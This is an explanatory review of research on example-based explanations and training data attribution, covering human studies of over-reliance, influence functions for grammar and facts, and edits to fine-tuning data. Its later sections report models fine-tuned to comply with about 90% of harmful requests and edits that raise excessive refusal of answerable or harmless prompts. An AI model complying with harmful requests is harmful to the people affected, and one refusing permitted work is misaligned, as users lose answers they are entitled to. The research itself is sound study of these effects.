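The argument from unnamed features makes an assumption about how people read training examples, and testing it means watching people use them. Experiments of this kind measure four outcomes, which don't always move together:

- whether people like the explanation
- whether they trust the system
- whether they can predict what the model will do
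- whether they notice when it is wrong

More trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it. When people follow a model that is wrong, researchers call it over-reliance.

### Liking the explanation and trusting the system

In the online game QuickDraw, people draw an object and a neural network tries to guess what it is. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) reports a study in which 1,150 players saw training drawings. If the network failed to recognise an avocado, some players saw training drawings of avocados, while others saw similar drawings of different objects. The first group felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable, even though it had just failed. The second kind of explanation didn't always have this effect, possibly because it exposed the network's limitations. Players rated their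 own understanding, so these results don't show whether they could predict the network's next guess.

Trust also depends on how often a system is wrong. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), which reports two experiments with 349 participants in all, people trusted a digit classifier less once its error rate rose above 4%.

Whether people like an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people used both training examples and feature-importance scores. Eleven preferred the scores, ten preferred the examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred the scores had made better decisions with the examples.

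Su and colleagues object that in the studies where people preferred other explanations to examples, the examples weren't faithful. That may be true, but participants usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, so it is unclear how much this affected their preferences.

### Predicting what the model will do

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured how well people could predict a model's outputs before and after they saw explanations. In the first test, people predicted the model's output for new inputs. In the second, they saw the explanation for one input and predicted the output for an altered version of it. Explanations that compared the input with typical cases improved predictions in the second test, for both text and tables. Users rated explanations that combined several methods among the highest, but these did not clearly improve predictions in either test.

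*ProtoTEx* (2022) gave people five training examples and asked them to guess a text classifier's decision. They were right 50% of the time with the examples most relevant to the decision and 43.3% of the time with random ones. Guessing would have given 40%. People could not decide in 8% of cases with the relevant examples and 23.3% with the random ones. If the undecided cases counted as misses, as the 40% figure implies, then wrong answers rose from about 33% with random examples to 42% with relevant ones, and about 55% of the answers people did give were right in both conditions. The relevant examples seem to have made people more willing to answer without making their answers more accurate.

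*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported better results from a study of a simulated driving agent. The study used ten ordinary scenarios, in which the agent drove safely, and ten with unfamiliar roads and obstacles that made it fail. Participants who saw typical cases for each of the agent's actions anticipated its failures better than those who saw no explanation, and they were no more confident overall.

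### Do examples make errors look more acceptable?

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, asked people to judge the answers of a network that read handwritten digits. Some participants also saw the three nearest training images. According to *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), the images made errors seem "less incorrect" but did not change how people judged correct answers.

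In both experiments in *Play MNIST For Me!*, people who were given training examples judged the classifier's errors to be more correct, even though they could read the digits without the network's help. A milder judgement may sometimes be reasonable, since misreading a badly written 4 that looks like several 9s is an understandable mistake.

The system looks for neighbours only within the class that the network predicted, which helps to explain the effect. It therefore shows the examples that best support the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. If the network classifies a 4 as a 9, for instance, the viewer sees the three 9s that look most like that 4, and no 4s.

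For an explanation to help people notice errors, it has to look different when the model is wrong. Bayes' rule shows how much a given explanation should change someone's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{explanation})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{explanation})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{explanation}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{explanation}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

In *HIVE* (2021), a study of image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Suppose they would find 90% of the explanations for right predictions convincing, and the model is right 80% of the time. A convincing explanation should then raise their confidence in a prediction from 80% to only 86%. If explanations were equally convincing for right and wrong predictions, they should not change anyone's confidence.

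The 60% figure covers both heat maps and explanations that match parts of the image to parts of training images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study's test of the second kind because participants had to rate vague qualities on a fine scale and couldn't see how strongly each part had matched, although the model uses this information. Later work has nonetheless found similar results. In *EPIC* (2025), people shown such matches were confident about correct predictions but had trouble identifying wrong ones. A survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), reports that example-based explanations often led people to rely more on predictions, even incorrect ones.

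### Typical examples for an unfamiliar script

People who don't know a subject can't easily tell whether an example resembles the input in the ways that matter. Ford and Keane (2025) tested this in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Their 98 online participants judged 36 of a network's answers, half of them wrong, and saw three training images with each.

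One group saw the nearest images from the predicted class, while the other saw typical ones. To choose the typical images, the researchers identified the parts of each digit that mattered most to the network, computed a median image for each class, and then selected the training images closest to the median in those parts.

| Measure | Nearest images | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong answers, from 1 to 5 | 2.83 | 2.49 |
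| Average rating of correct answers, from 1 to 5 | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Participants judged the network's answer correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Participants misjudged it | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical images made errors easier to notice without making people doubt correct answers. The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the images or how much they trusted the system. Both groups found the images less helpful when the network was wrong.

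The typical images were less similar to the digit in question than the nearest images were. The formula that ranks them uses only the class that the network predicted, not the digit itself, so people can learn very little from them about why the network gave its answer. But people can use them like a chart of the script to check the answer for themselves. An explanation can therefore help people find errors even if it isn't a faithful account of the decision. The study had no group without images, so we can't tell whether the nearest images helped people or misled them.

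### Using what people already know

The strongest evidence in favour of examples comes from Chen and colleagues' study. Half of the 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. The other half read online biographies and chose among five professions. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then again with a model's prediction and an explanation. For half of the cases, the explanation gave the two nearest training examples, each with its correct label and the model's prediction. For the rest, it gave feature scores. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on 62.5% of them.

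| Condition | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on professions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With prediction and feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With prediction and training examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People did better with the examples than either they or the model did alone. Just copying the neighbours' labels would have made them right about 60% of the time, so that can't be all they did.

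The participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show how examples can add to what people know. One was inclined to call someone a psychologist, but noticed that a training biography mentioned the same organisation, worked out that it involved teaching, and switched to "teacher". Another rejected the model's answer, "teacher", because the biography mentioned the same sort of art venues as the biographies of two professors. Feature scores gave people less information to use, and several participants said the highlighted words stopped them from reading the text properly.

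When the model was wrong, participants with examples were about as accurate on average as they had been alone. But this average hides a large difference. Adding up Chen and colleagues' counts for the two tasks gives these results for the 78 decisions in which the model was wrong and people saw examples:

| Model's predictions for the two examples | Decisions | Right when alone | Right with the examples |
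|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 13 | 9 |

People noticed most of the model's errors when they could see that it had also been wrong about two similar cases. On the model's other errors, they did worse than they had done alone, which is over-reliance. In the 130 decisions where the model was right, it was never wrong about both examples, so two wrong predictions were strong evidence of an error. The improvement seems to depend heavily on showing whether the model was right about the examples, not only on showing the examples themselves. However, the numbers are small, and each person made several of these decisions.

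Examples may be especially useful to people who know little about a subject, because noticing a poor record takes no expertise. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. However, people selected for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway.

The study also had no prediction-only condition, so comparing people who had examples with people working alone can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the model's advice. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) made a more useful comparison. People decided whether to accept a classifier's labels for photographs. Some saw only its confidence score, while others also saw a heat map or the three nearest training images. The training images were consistently among the most effective aids, including for photographs altered to fool the classifier. Most people know what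 everyday objects look like, so they could easily spot a mismatch.

### Clinicians estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separately tested the effects of the prediction and the examples on ten clinicians. Each clinician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and parts of training images that the model had matched to the scan. These examples were part of the model's computation, and the four parts shown accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average.

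| Information available | Average error | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 23.5 days | 3.18 |
| Scan and model's estimate | 15.7 days | 3.33 |
| Scan, estimate and training examples | 14.3 days | 3.39 |

The model's estimate greatly reduced the clinicians' errors. The further improvement with examples was not statistically significant, and it could have come from practice, since everyone saw the examples last. The clinicians became slightly more confident but did not follow the model's advice significantly more often. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, but this change was not significant either. Relying more on the model would have helped here, because its average error was only 9.4 days.

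Some clinicians found the examples confusing. One couldn't understand why they came from fetuses of completely different ages. This was probably because the researchers had let each example count towards several ages, since different ages share many features. The examples reflected how the model worked, but they looked wrong to someone who expected a 30-week fetus to resemble other 30-week fetuses. Clinicians also normally estimate age by measuring the head, so judging it by visual similarity was unfamiliar.

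With the examples, six clinicians made smaller errors and four made larger ones. The changes ranged from an error 7.1 days smaller to one 4.6 days larger. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit.

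## Grammar and facts in language models: do influential texts contain what was learned?

A language model learns most of its grammar and facts during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", we would expect the training sentences that led to that answer to mention both France and Paris. But a ranking of training sentences by influence is hard to check, because nobody knows which of the many millions of sentences the model learned the fact from.

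*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) first applied the influence formula to large language models. According to *Under the Influence*, that study's researchers inspected the top-ranked texts and found that surface features mattered more than meaning. Dai and colleagues add that the influential texts shared fewer words with the query in larger models. These observations don't show whether the texts taught the model anything. In November 2026, *Under the Influence* reported an experiment designed to have a known answer.

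### Removing a pattern and training again

The researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and then took three steps:

1. They removed every sentence they could find with that property and trained a second model on the rest.
2. They picked out the test sentences that the original model got right and the second model got wrong.
3. They ranked the original training sentences by their influence on these test sentences, and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed group.

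Each grammar test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differs from it as little as possible, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

The pair also helps with the ranking. A training sentence can support "The boy hurt himself" for reasons unrelated to reflexives, for example because it is about a boy. The researchers therefore subtracted its influence on the incorrect sentence, s⁻, from its influence on the correct one, s⁺:

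$$\Delta(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

Suppose "The boy hurt a dog" scores 0.30 for the correct sentence and 0.29 for the incorrect one, while "The king blamed himself" scores 0.25 and 0.05. The dog sentence ranks higher by the first score alone, but subtracting the second score leaves it with only 0.01, compared with 0.20 for the king sentence.

The largest model in the grammar tests had 356 million parameters and learned from 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public-domain and openly licensed text. The table gives its accuracy with and without the pattern in its training data. The last column is the share of the top ten that had the pattern, using the best of three versions of the influence formula:

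| Pattern | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, pattern removed | Share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words that usually need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
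| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so for three of the patterns the second model had lost the ability or never acquired it. It remained good at the "there are" pattern, perhaps because the filter missed some examples. When the researchers checked 100 candidate sentences by hand, they found that the filter had caught only 78% of the real cases.

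The subtraction mattered most for reflexives and for words like "anymore", where ranking by the correct sentence alone found far fewer examples of the pattern. Someone asking why a model wrote a particular sentence has only that sentence, so they would first have to make up a suitable incorrect one.

### Why word matching found every reflexive

The researchers compared influence with BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 uses no information about the model. For reflexives, all of BM25's top ten sentences had the pattern, compared with 30% for the best influence method.

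This perfect score provides little evidence about what taught the model. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so subtracting the second sentence's BM25 scores from the first's amounts to searching for "himself". The researchers had also used a list of such words to decide which sentences to remove, after a filter based on grammatical analysis missed too many. The search therefore uses nearly the same criterion as the definition of the right answer.

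BM25 did about as well as the best influence method on word order after "which", but worse on the other two patterns. It probably did worse on "anymore" because the two test sentences differ only in "not", and most sentences with "not" contain no word like "anymore".

The removal experiment also shows less about reflexives than it seems to. The second model was trained without any sentence containing "himself" or "herself", so it had to choose between two words it had never seen and unsurprisingly did no better than chance. This shows that the model needs to see the words, but not which sentences it learned from when it matched "himself" with "boy". A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help it learn that match, and the researchers found a related feature of this kind in most of the influential sentences that lacked the target pattern.

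Even so, 96% of the influential sentences that contained a reflexive pronoun had the same one as the test sentence. Either the model learned about each word largely separately, or the scores favour exact matches.

### Facts that survive the removal of their sources

For facts, the researchers used a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer above every other candidate in three different wordings. They excluded facts whose two entities appeared together in fewer than ten training sentences, since the model had little chance of learning those.

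For every fact the model had learned, they removed the sentences that named both of its entities. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that named it alone. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia and from 18.8% to 15.1% for the model trained on openly licensed text.

These small drops are net figures. The 3,221 facts tested on the Wikipedia models divide up as follows:

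| | Right after removal | Wrong after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Right with all text | 398 | 261 |
| Wrong with all text | 158 | 2,404 |

The model lost about 40% of the facts it had previously gotten right, a much larger effect than one would infer from 3 points. But it still got the other 60% right without the sentences it was expected to learn them from, and it got 158 other facts right for the first time.

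The researchers attribute the gains to interference between facts. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw makes a model less likely to answer "Warsaw" when asked for the Czech capital, so it can answer "Prague" instead. Chance may also explain some of the gains and some of the 261 losses, because the researchers trained each model once and with its data in a different order.

A model could still get a filtered fact right in several ways. The filter recognises many names for each entity but probably not all of them, so some mentions may remain in the training data. The model can also guess well. If it has to name a country's capital, the country's most frequently mentioned city is a good choice, and the model can learn how often cities are mentioned from sentences that don't identify the capital. If the filter caught every mention of a rare entity, a correct answer about it is almost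 certainly a guess.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (*Rewriting History*, 2025) also found that such removals explain only part of what a model learns. They start from a saved copy of a partly trained model, change selected documents in the next stretch of its training data, and rerun training on that stretch. When they broke up passages where a fact's subject and object appeared together, the model was worse at learning the fact but often still learned it. Documents found by standard search methods also didn't fully account for the model's answers to more complex questions. Because the method leaves earlier training unchanged, the model may already have learned part of a fact before the edited stretch. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that a feature of the data can be a real cause of a behaviour without being the only one.

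### What the top ten contained

Influence functions did worse on facts than on most of the grammar. For the model trained on openly licensed text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities, compared with at most 26% for the Wikipedia model.

Both figures are far above chance, because the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only 1.2% of the Wikipedia text, and those for any single fact were a tiny fraction of it. But the search was easier than a real one because, to save computation, the researchers ranked all the sentences about the fact against a sample of only five million others. The full Wikipedia collection has about 196 million sentences, nearly 40 times as many.

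Among the Wikipedia model's top-ten sentences, ranked with the version of the formula that had done best on grammar, 19% named both entities and 66% named just one. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Others expressed the right kind of relation but with a different answer, for example by calling some city the capital of Germany.

One reading of these results is that texts score highly for features that merely occur alongside the fact. The fragments support this reading. A dateline from Buenos Aires, for example, probably taught the model little about Argentina, but the researchers had scaled every sentence's gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

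The other reading is that the scores are roughly right and the model learns facts from indirect evidence, not only from sentences that state them. A sentence that mentions only Paris makes "Paris" a more likely answer to many questions, including the one about France. Examples about other countries could teach the model that "the capital of" comes before the name of a country and that the answer is a city.

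To decide between these readings, one has to remove the high-ranking indirect sentences, retrain the model and see whether it gets worse. Counting the sentences that contain both names isn't enough.

### 270 retrained models

To study grammar, Dai and colleagues trained five language models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked all the sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the direct examples, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, and trained again from the same starting parameters with the data in the same order. They produced 270 retrained models, including those for the control experiments.

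For all 15 patterns in all five models, removing the indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Dai and colleagues measured this loss on test sentences they had not used for the ranking. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most words with the test sentences lowered accuracy much less, so word overlap doesn't explain the result.

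Removing the indirect evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on the other patterns by a median of only 0.3. The larger drops on other patterns make sense. For instance, the evidence for "this sketch" and for "these gray books" overlapped by 38%, and removing either set lowered accuracy on the other pattern by about 8 points.

Five patterns had enough direct examples for Dai and colleagues to remove 60,000 of those instead. These are the accuracies, averaged over the five models:

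| Example of the pattern | All text | Random sentences removed | Direct examples removed | Indirect evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman (not "women") cleans every public park | 92.6% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer (not "suffers") | 73.6% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 64.2% |
| A sketch of lights doesn't (not "don't") appear | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
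| Jeffrey's sons are insulted (not "smiled") by Tina | 86.9% | 86.6% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
| No man has revealed more than (not "at least") 5 forks | 74.6% | 72.5% | 71.3% | 40.1% |

The last two columns do not show that indirect examples teach more than direct ones. The indirect sentences were the most influential of more than two million, while the direct ones were a random sample, and many other direct examples stayed in the training data. A fairer test would remove the most influential direct examples.

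Whether evidence counts as indirect also depends on the definition. One of the patterns concerns reflexives that refer back past a relative clause, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves." The indirect evidence for it included the statement that several of ESPN's personalities "also portray themselves". This has a reflexive but no relative clause, so Dai and colleagues call it indirect, although the filter in *Under the Influence* would have treated it as a direct example of a reflexive. In one of the clearer cases, "those products" counted as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and its noun only because "products" was missing from the filter's list of nouns. Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample by hand to see how common such cases were.

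Some of the largest drops are hard to interpret. On pairs such as "Should I ever join?" and the ungrammatical "I should ever join", the original models were right only 31% of the time, and removing the indirect evidence lowered this to 4%. Choosing at random would be right about half the time. The removal therefore strengthened an existing preference for the wrong sentence, which is different from removing knowledge of the rule.

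Despite these problems, the experiment is strong evidence that influential sentences can matter without containing the pattern as its researchers defined it. It also shows that the share of direct examples depends on how far down the list one looks. For quantifiers after "there are", direct examples made up 90% of the top 100 sentences, 61% of the top 1,000 and 15% of the top 60,000. The 90% figure is consistent with the 86% in *Under the Influence*. A user who reads ten examples may see almost only direct ones, even though much of the model's ability depends on thousands of others.

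Dai and colleagues tested only grammar, so this doesn't answer the question for facts. A rule about reflexives applies to many sentences, so many different texts can help a model learn it. A person's birthplace is a more isolated fact, which a model may be able to guess but can't work out from sentences about other people.

### Finding the words that state a fact

Fact tracing tests whether a method can find the training texts that state a fact. As in Chang and colleagues' experiments, word matching has often done better at this than gradients. *Under the Influence* describes an early example from 2022, in which Ekin Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't yet know, and BM25 found the right texts more reliably than TracIn. Later, Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for the documents that supported factual answers from models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. These documents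 were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts, which allows a clearer test of whether the scores are at fault. In one task, the documents describe rules for sending objects to queues named "Birch" or "Cedar", depending on a property such as whether a vehicle has stalled. The usual score gave the most weight to the names of the objects and little to the words that state the outcome. One document that taught the relevant rule was ranked 1,499th out of 1,500.

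This is the effect mentioned earlier, that a confidently predicted word has almost no gradient. If p is the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

where the loss on the right is based on the odds, p/(1 - p), instead of the probability. With the usual loss, a word that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 keeps only 1% of its contribution, while a word with a probability of 0.2 keeps 80%.

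Using the odds-based loss moved the document from 1,499th place to 12th. Yu and colleagues also tried scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring words alone, so that irrelevant words wouldn't dilute the result. The table shows how often a simple gradient method found the right documents in a second task, about invented functions, with many misleading documents mixed in:

| Words counted | Usual loss | Odds-based loss |
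|---|---|---|
| All words | 1% | 35% |
| Ten highest-scoring words | 30% | 100% |

In this case the problem was clearly the scores, because the model had learned the facts from these documents and its gradients contained enough information to identify every one of them.

The odds-based loss also improved the results of Yu and colleagues' retraining tests on real facts, but counting only the top ten words made little further difference there. Both experiments used fine-tuning, and we don't yet know whether the same change would remove the datelines and single names from the top ten for facts learned in pretraining.

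BM25 did well on the invented facts too, but mainly because each function or rule had distinctive words that also appeared in the question. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training examples on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately, but there was little agreement between methods based on gradients, those based on internal states and those based on shared words. So even if word matching finds the passage that states a fact, its ranking can't replace an estimate of influence.

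### Scoring examples against a concept

The subtraction in *Under the Influence* is a way to tell the method which feature of a sentence matters. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, do this more directly. They look for a direction in the model's representation that corresponds to a concept, such as malice. For an input x, the strength of the concept is the product of the direction v and the representation a(x). The new score replaces the gradient of the test loss in the influence formula with the gradient of this strength:

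$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta \big(v^\top a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

It therefore estimates how much a training example strengthened the concept, whatever words the model happened to use.

A model fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and malicious opinions gave violent advice about revenge in one test answer, but also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by topic. The ordinary influence formula returned topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept-based score returned criminality, oppression and conspiracy theories, mostly from the malicious half of the data.

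They also tested the scores by retraining. They fine-tuned models on four data sets, each half harmless and half bad in some way, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Removing the examples with the highest concept-based scores reduced the models' malice, as judged by another language model, more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence. The two methods took about the same time.

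A method that is about 20 times faster multiplies the concept direction by the training example's representation. This measures only resemblance and doesn't estimate how training on the example affected the model, but it sometimes worked as well. On a collection of real conversations, a model trained on the 5% of examples that the method rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its malice score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. But the method sometimes failed completely when the training data looked unlike the behaviour, as when training on mathematics problems with mistakes made a model malicious.

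Kowal and colleagues didn't test grammar or facts from pretraining. For a grammatical pattern, one could look for a direction that separates singular from plural subjects. A single fact is harder because the direction would have to represent the link between, for example, Paris and France. A direction for "Paris" alone might return more sentences that name only the city. Either way, the user has to choose the concept before searching, as with the curve that Han and colleagues fitted.

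## Unanswerable questions: deleting examples compared with rewriting them

A language model asked how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world should decline to give a date, because nobody knows. Researchers call this abstention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make four language models abstain more or less often by editing their fine-tuning examples. They deleted influential examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, then made the same edits to random examples for comparison. This comparison is important because influence scores had often done no better than chance at choosing examples for language models.

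### How 300 questions define the behaviour

Influence functions need a single number to explain, and abstention is a habit that shows up in many answers. Luo and colleagues therefore collected 300 questions that a model should decline. Most either have no known answer or rest on a false statement. Another language model wrote a one-sentence refusal for each. The number f is the average log-probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the words of these refusals:

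$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{j=1}^{300} \frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j} \log p_\theta\big(y_{j,t} \mid x_j,\, y_{j,<t}\big)$$

Here x_j is a question, y_j its refusal and T_j the refusal's length in tokens. Replacing the test loss with f in the influence formula gives each training example z a score, I_f(z). A positive score predicts that giving z more weight will make refusals more likely. The researchers ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by this score and took the 1,600 highest (2.5%), called supporting examples here, and the 1,600 lowest, called opposing examples. In one supporting example, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines because she is fictional. In one opposing example, a user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response confidently compares them.

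According to the formula, doubling the weight of supporting examples or deleting opposing ones should increase abstention, and the reverse edits should reduce it. Luo and colleagues rewrote responses using stock replies. To encourage abstention, they chose from 80 general refusals. To discourage it, they used 20 offers to help, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." These replies are crude because training on the refusals can make a model decline questions it could answer, and the offers don't answer anything.

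For each edit, the researchers fine-tuned the same starting model with the data in the same order. They tested each resulting model on up to 1,800 new prompts, some answerable and some not, and another language model judged which replies were abstentions.

### What each edit did

Deleting or doubling examples had weak, unstable effects. Abstention sometimes even rose when the researchers deleted examples that supported it or gave more weight to examples that opposed it. Trying other weights, or editing 800 or 3,200 examples, produced no consistent pattern.

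Rewriting worked in both directions, and its effect generally grew with the number of examples. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after the researchers had rewritten responses as refusals. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters:

| Model | No edit | Random examples | Supporting examples | Opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
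| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting examples chosen by influence achieved 2 to 16 percentage points more than rewriting random ones. The gains were largest for the two kinds of question that defined the target. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting influential examples often achieved less than rewriting random ones, so the models hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.

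The models also refused more answerable questions after the edit. OLMo2-7B chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 70.1% of all questions before the edit and 70.0% after the researchers rewrote the opposing examples, so the extra correct refusals must have come with about as many wrong ones. Working back from the published averages, the model refused roughly 11% of answerable questions before the edit and 24% after it. Luo and colleagues call the penalty minor, but it might matter to users who mostly ask answerable questions.

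Other abilities changed little. In OLMo2-1B, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 38.7% to about 36%, but random rewriting caused a similar drop. Scores on a test of common sense stayed almost the same.

### Harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo2-7B, this time using 300 harmful requests to define the target. Averaging their results on five tests of harmful requests gives the scores below. Higher scores are safer, and the model without edits scored 80.5:

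| Edit | Supporting examples | Opposing examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite as refusals | 84.9 | 81.8 | 79.7 |
| Rewrite as offers to help | 45.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Double the weight | 78.6 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
| Delete | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.2 |

Doubling the weight of supporting examples lowered the score slightly, when it should have raised it. Deleting random examples lowered it more than deleting supporting ones did. *LoRIF* (2026) points out that part of any drop after deletion may come from shorter training, since a smaller data set means fewer training steps. This is another reason to compare with random deletion as well as with the unedited model.

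Rewriting responses as offers to help made the model much less safe whichever examples the researchers chose. Supporting examples selected by influence had a larger effect than random ones, but opposing examples had the same average effect as random ones. As with the revised film reviews, much of the change came from the new text itself.

Teaching the model to refuse also lowered its score on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The score fell from 51.6 to 25.2 after the researchers rewrote supporting examples as refusals, which they attribute to excessive refusal. But the score also fell to 25.2 when they rewrote the same examples as offers to help, so excessive refusal can't fully explain the low score.

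### Why the score was not a forecast of rewriting

Rewriting an example amounts to deleting the old question and response and adding the same question with a new response. For N training examples, an influence estimate of this edit would be

$$\text{change in } f \approx \frac{1}{N}\big[I_f(x,\tilde y) - I_f(x,y)\big]$$

where y is the old response and ỹ the new one. Luo and colleagues ranked examples by I_f(x, y) alone, which contains no information about the new response.

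Suppose a supporting example has a score of +2, an opposing one has a score of -2, and a refusal to either question would score +10. Leaving out the factor 1/N, the formula predicts that deleting the supporting example would change f by -2 and deleting the opposing one would change it by +2. Rewriting them as refusals would change f by +8 and +12 respectively. Both rewrites increase abstention, mostly because of the +10, but rewriting the opposing example has more effect. In three of the four models, rewriting opposing examples did work better than rewriting supporting ones. Relabelling C in the three-point regression also had a much larger effect than C's influence score suggested.

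The researchers calculated scores for the new responses afterwards. Rewriting the opposing examples as refusals changed their scores from negative to positive, a larger shift than in any other group. So the formula may predict the direction of a rewrite's effect if it is given the rewritten example. The main results don't test this use, and the researchers say that rewriting should not count as a realisation of the original prediction.

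The ranking was still useful for choosing which examples to change. On OLMo2-1B, choosing examples this way had larger and more lasting effects than using several alternatives, including TRAK, gradient size and training loss. Ranking by the size of the influence score, ignoring its sign, also worked well. This makes sense if the scores mainly identify questions related to abstention, regardless of what the original response taught.

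Luo and colleagues also chose examples whose representations were most similar to those of unanswerable questions, but this was less reliable than choosing examples by influence. Rewriting the similar examples as offers to help worked about as well as using influential examples, but rewriting them as refusals added little, probably because many already contained refusals. More of the influential examples had room for change. The list from OLMo2-1B generally remained better than a random list for the other three models, so reusing it could save a lot of computation.

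### Selections no better than chance

Earlier results give good reason to doubt influence scores for language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a dataset in which about 8% of the examples were harmful. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, because the model then complied with about 90% of new harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone.

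The researchers used three influence methods to find the training example that most influenced a harmful answer. The methods picked a harmful example between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, less often than random choice would have (about 8%). For an answer about insider trading, one method picked advice on recycling paper. Comparing representations picked a harmful example 98% of the time.

Li and colleagues blame several things, starting with damping. In a large model, damping can outweigh most of the real curvature, so the compute-heavy formula gives much the same ranking as a simple comparison of gradients. The model may also not have reached a minimum, which was also a problem in retraining tests on smaller networks.

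Their third argument is weaker. They found that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters about equally far, although only the harmful kind changed the model's behaviour much. But the influence formula also uses the test gradient, so it accounts for the direction of the movement as well as the distance.

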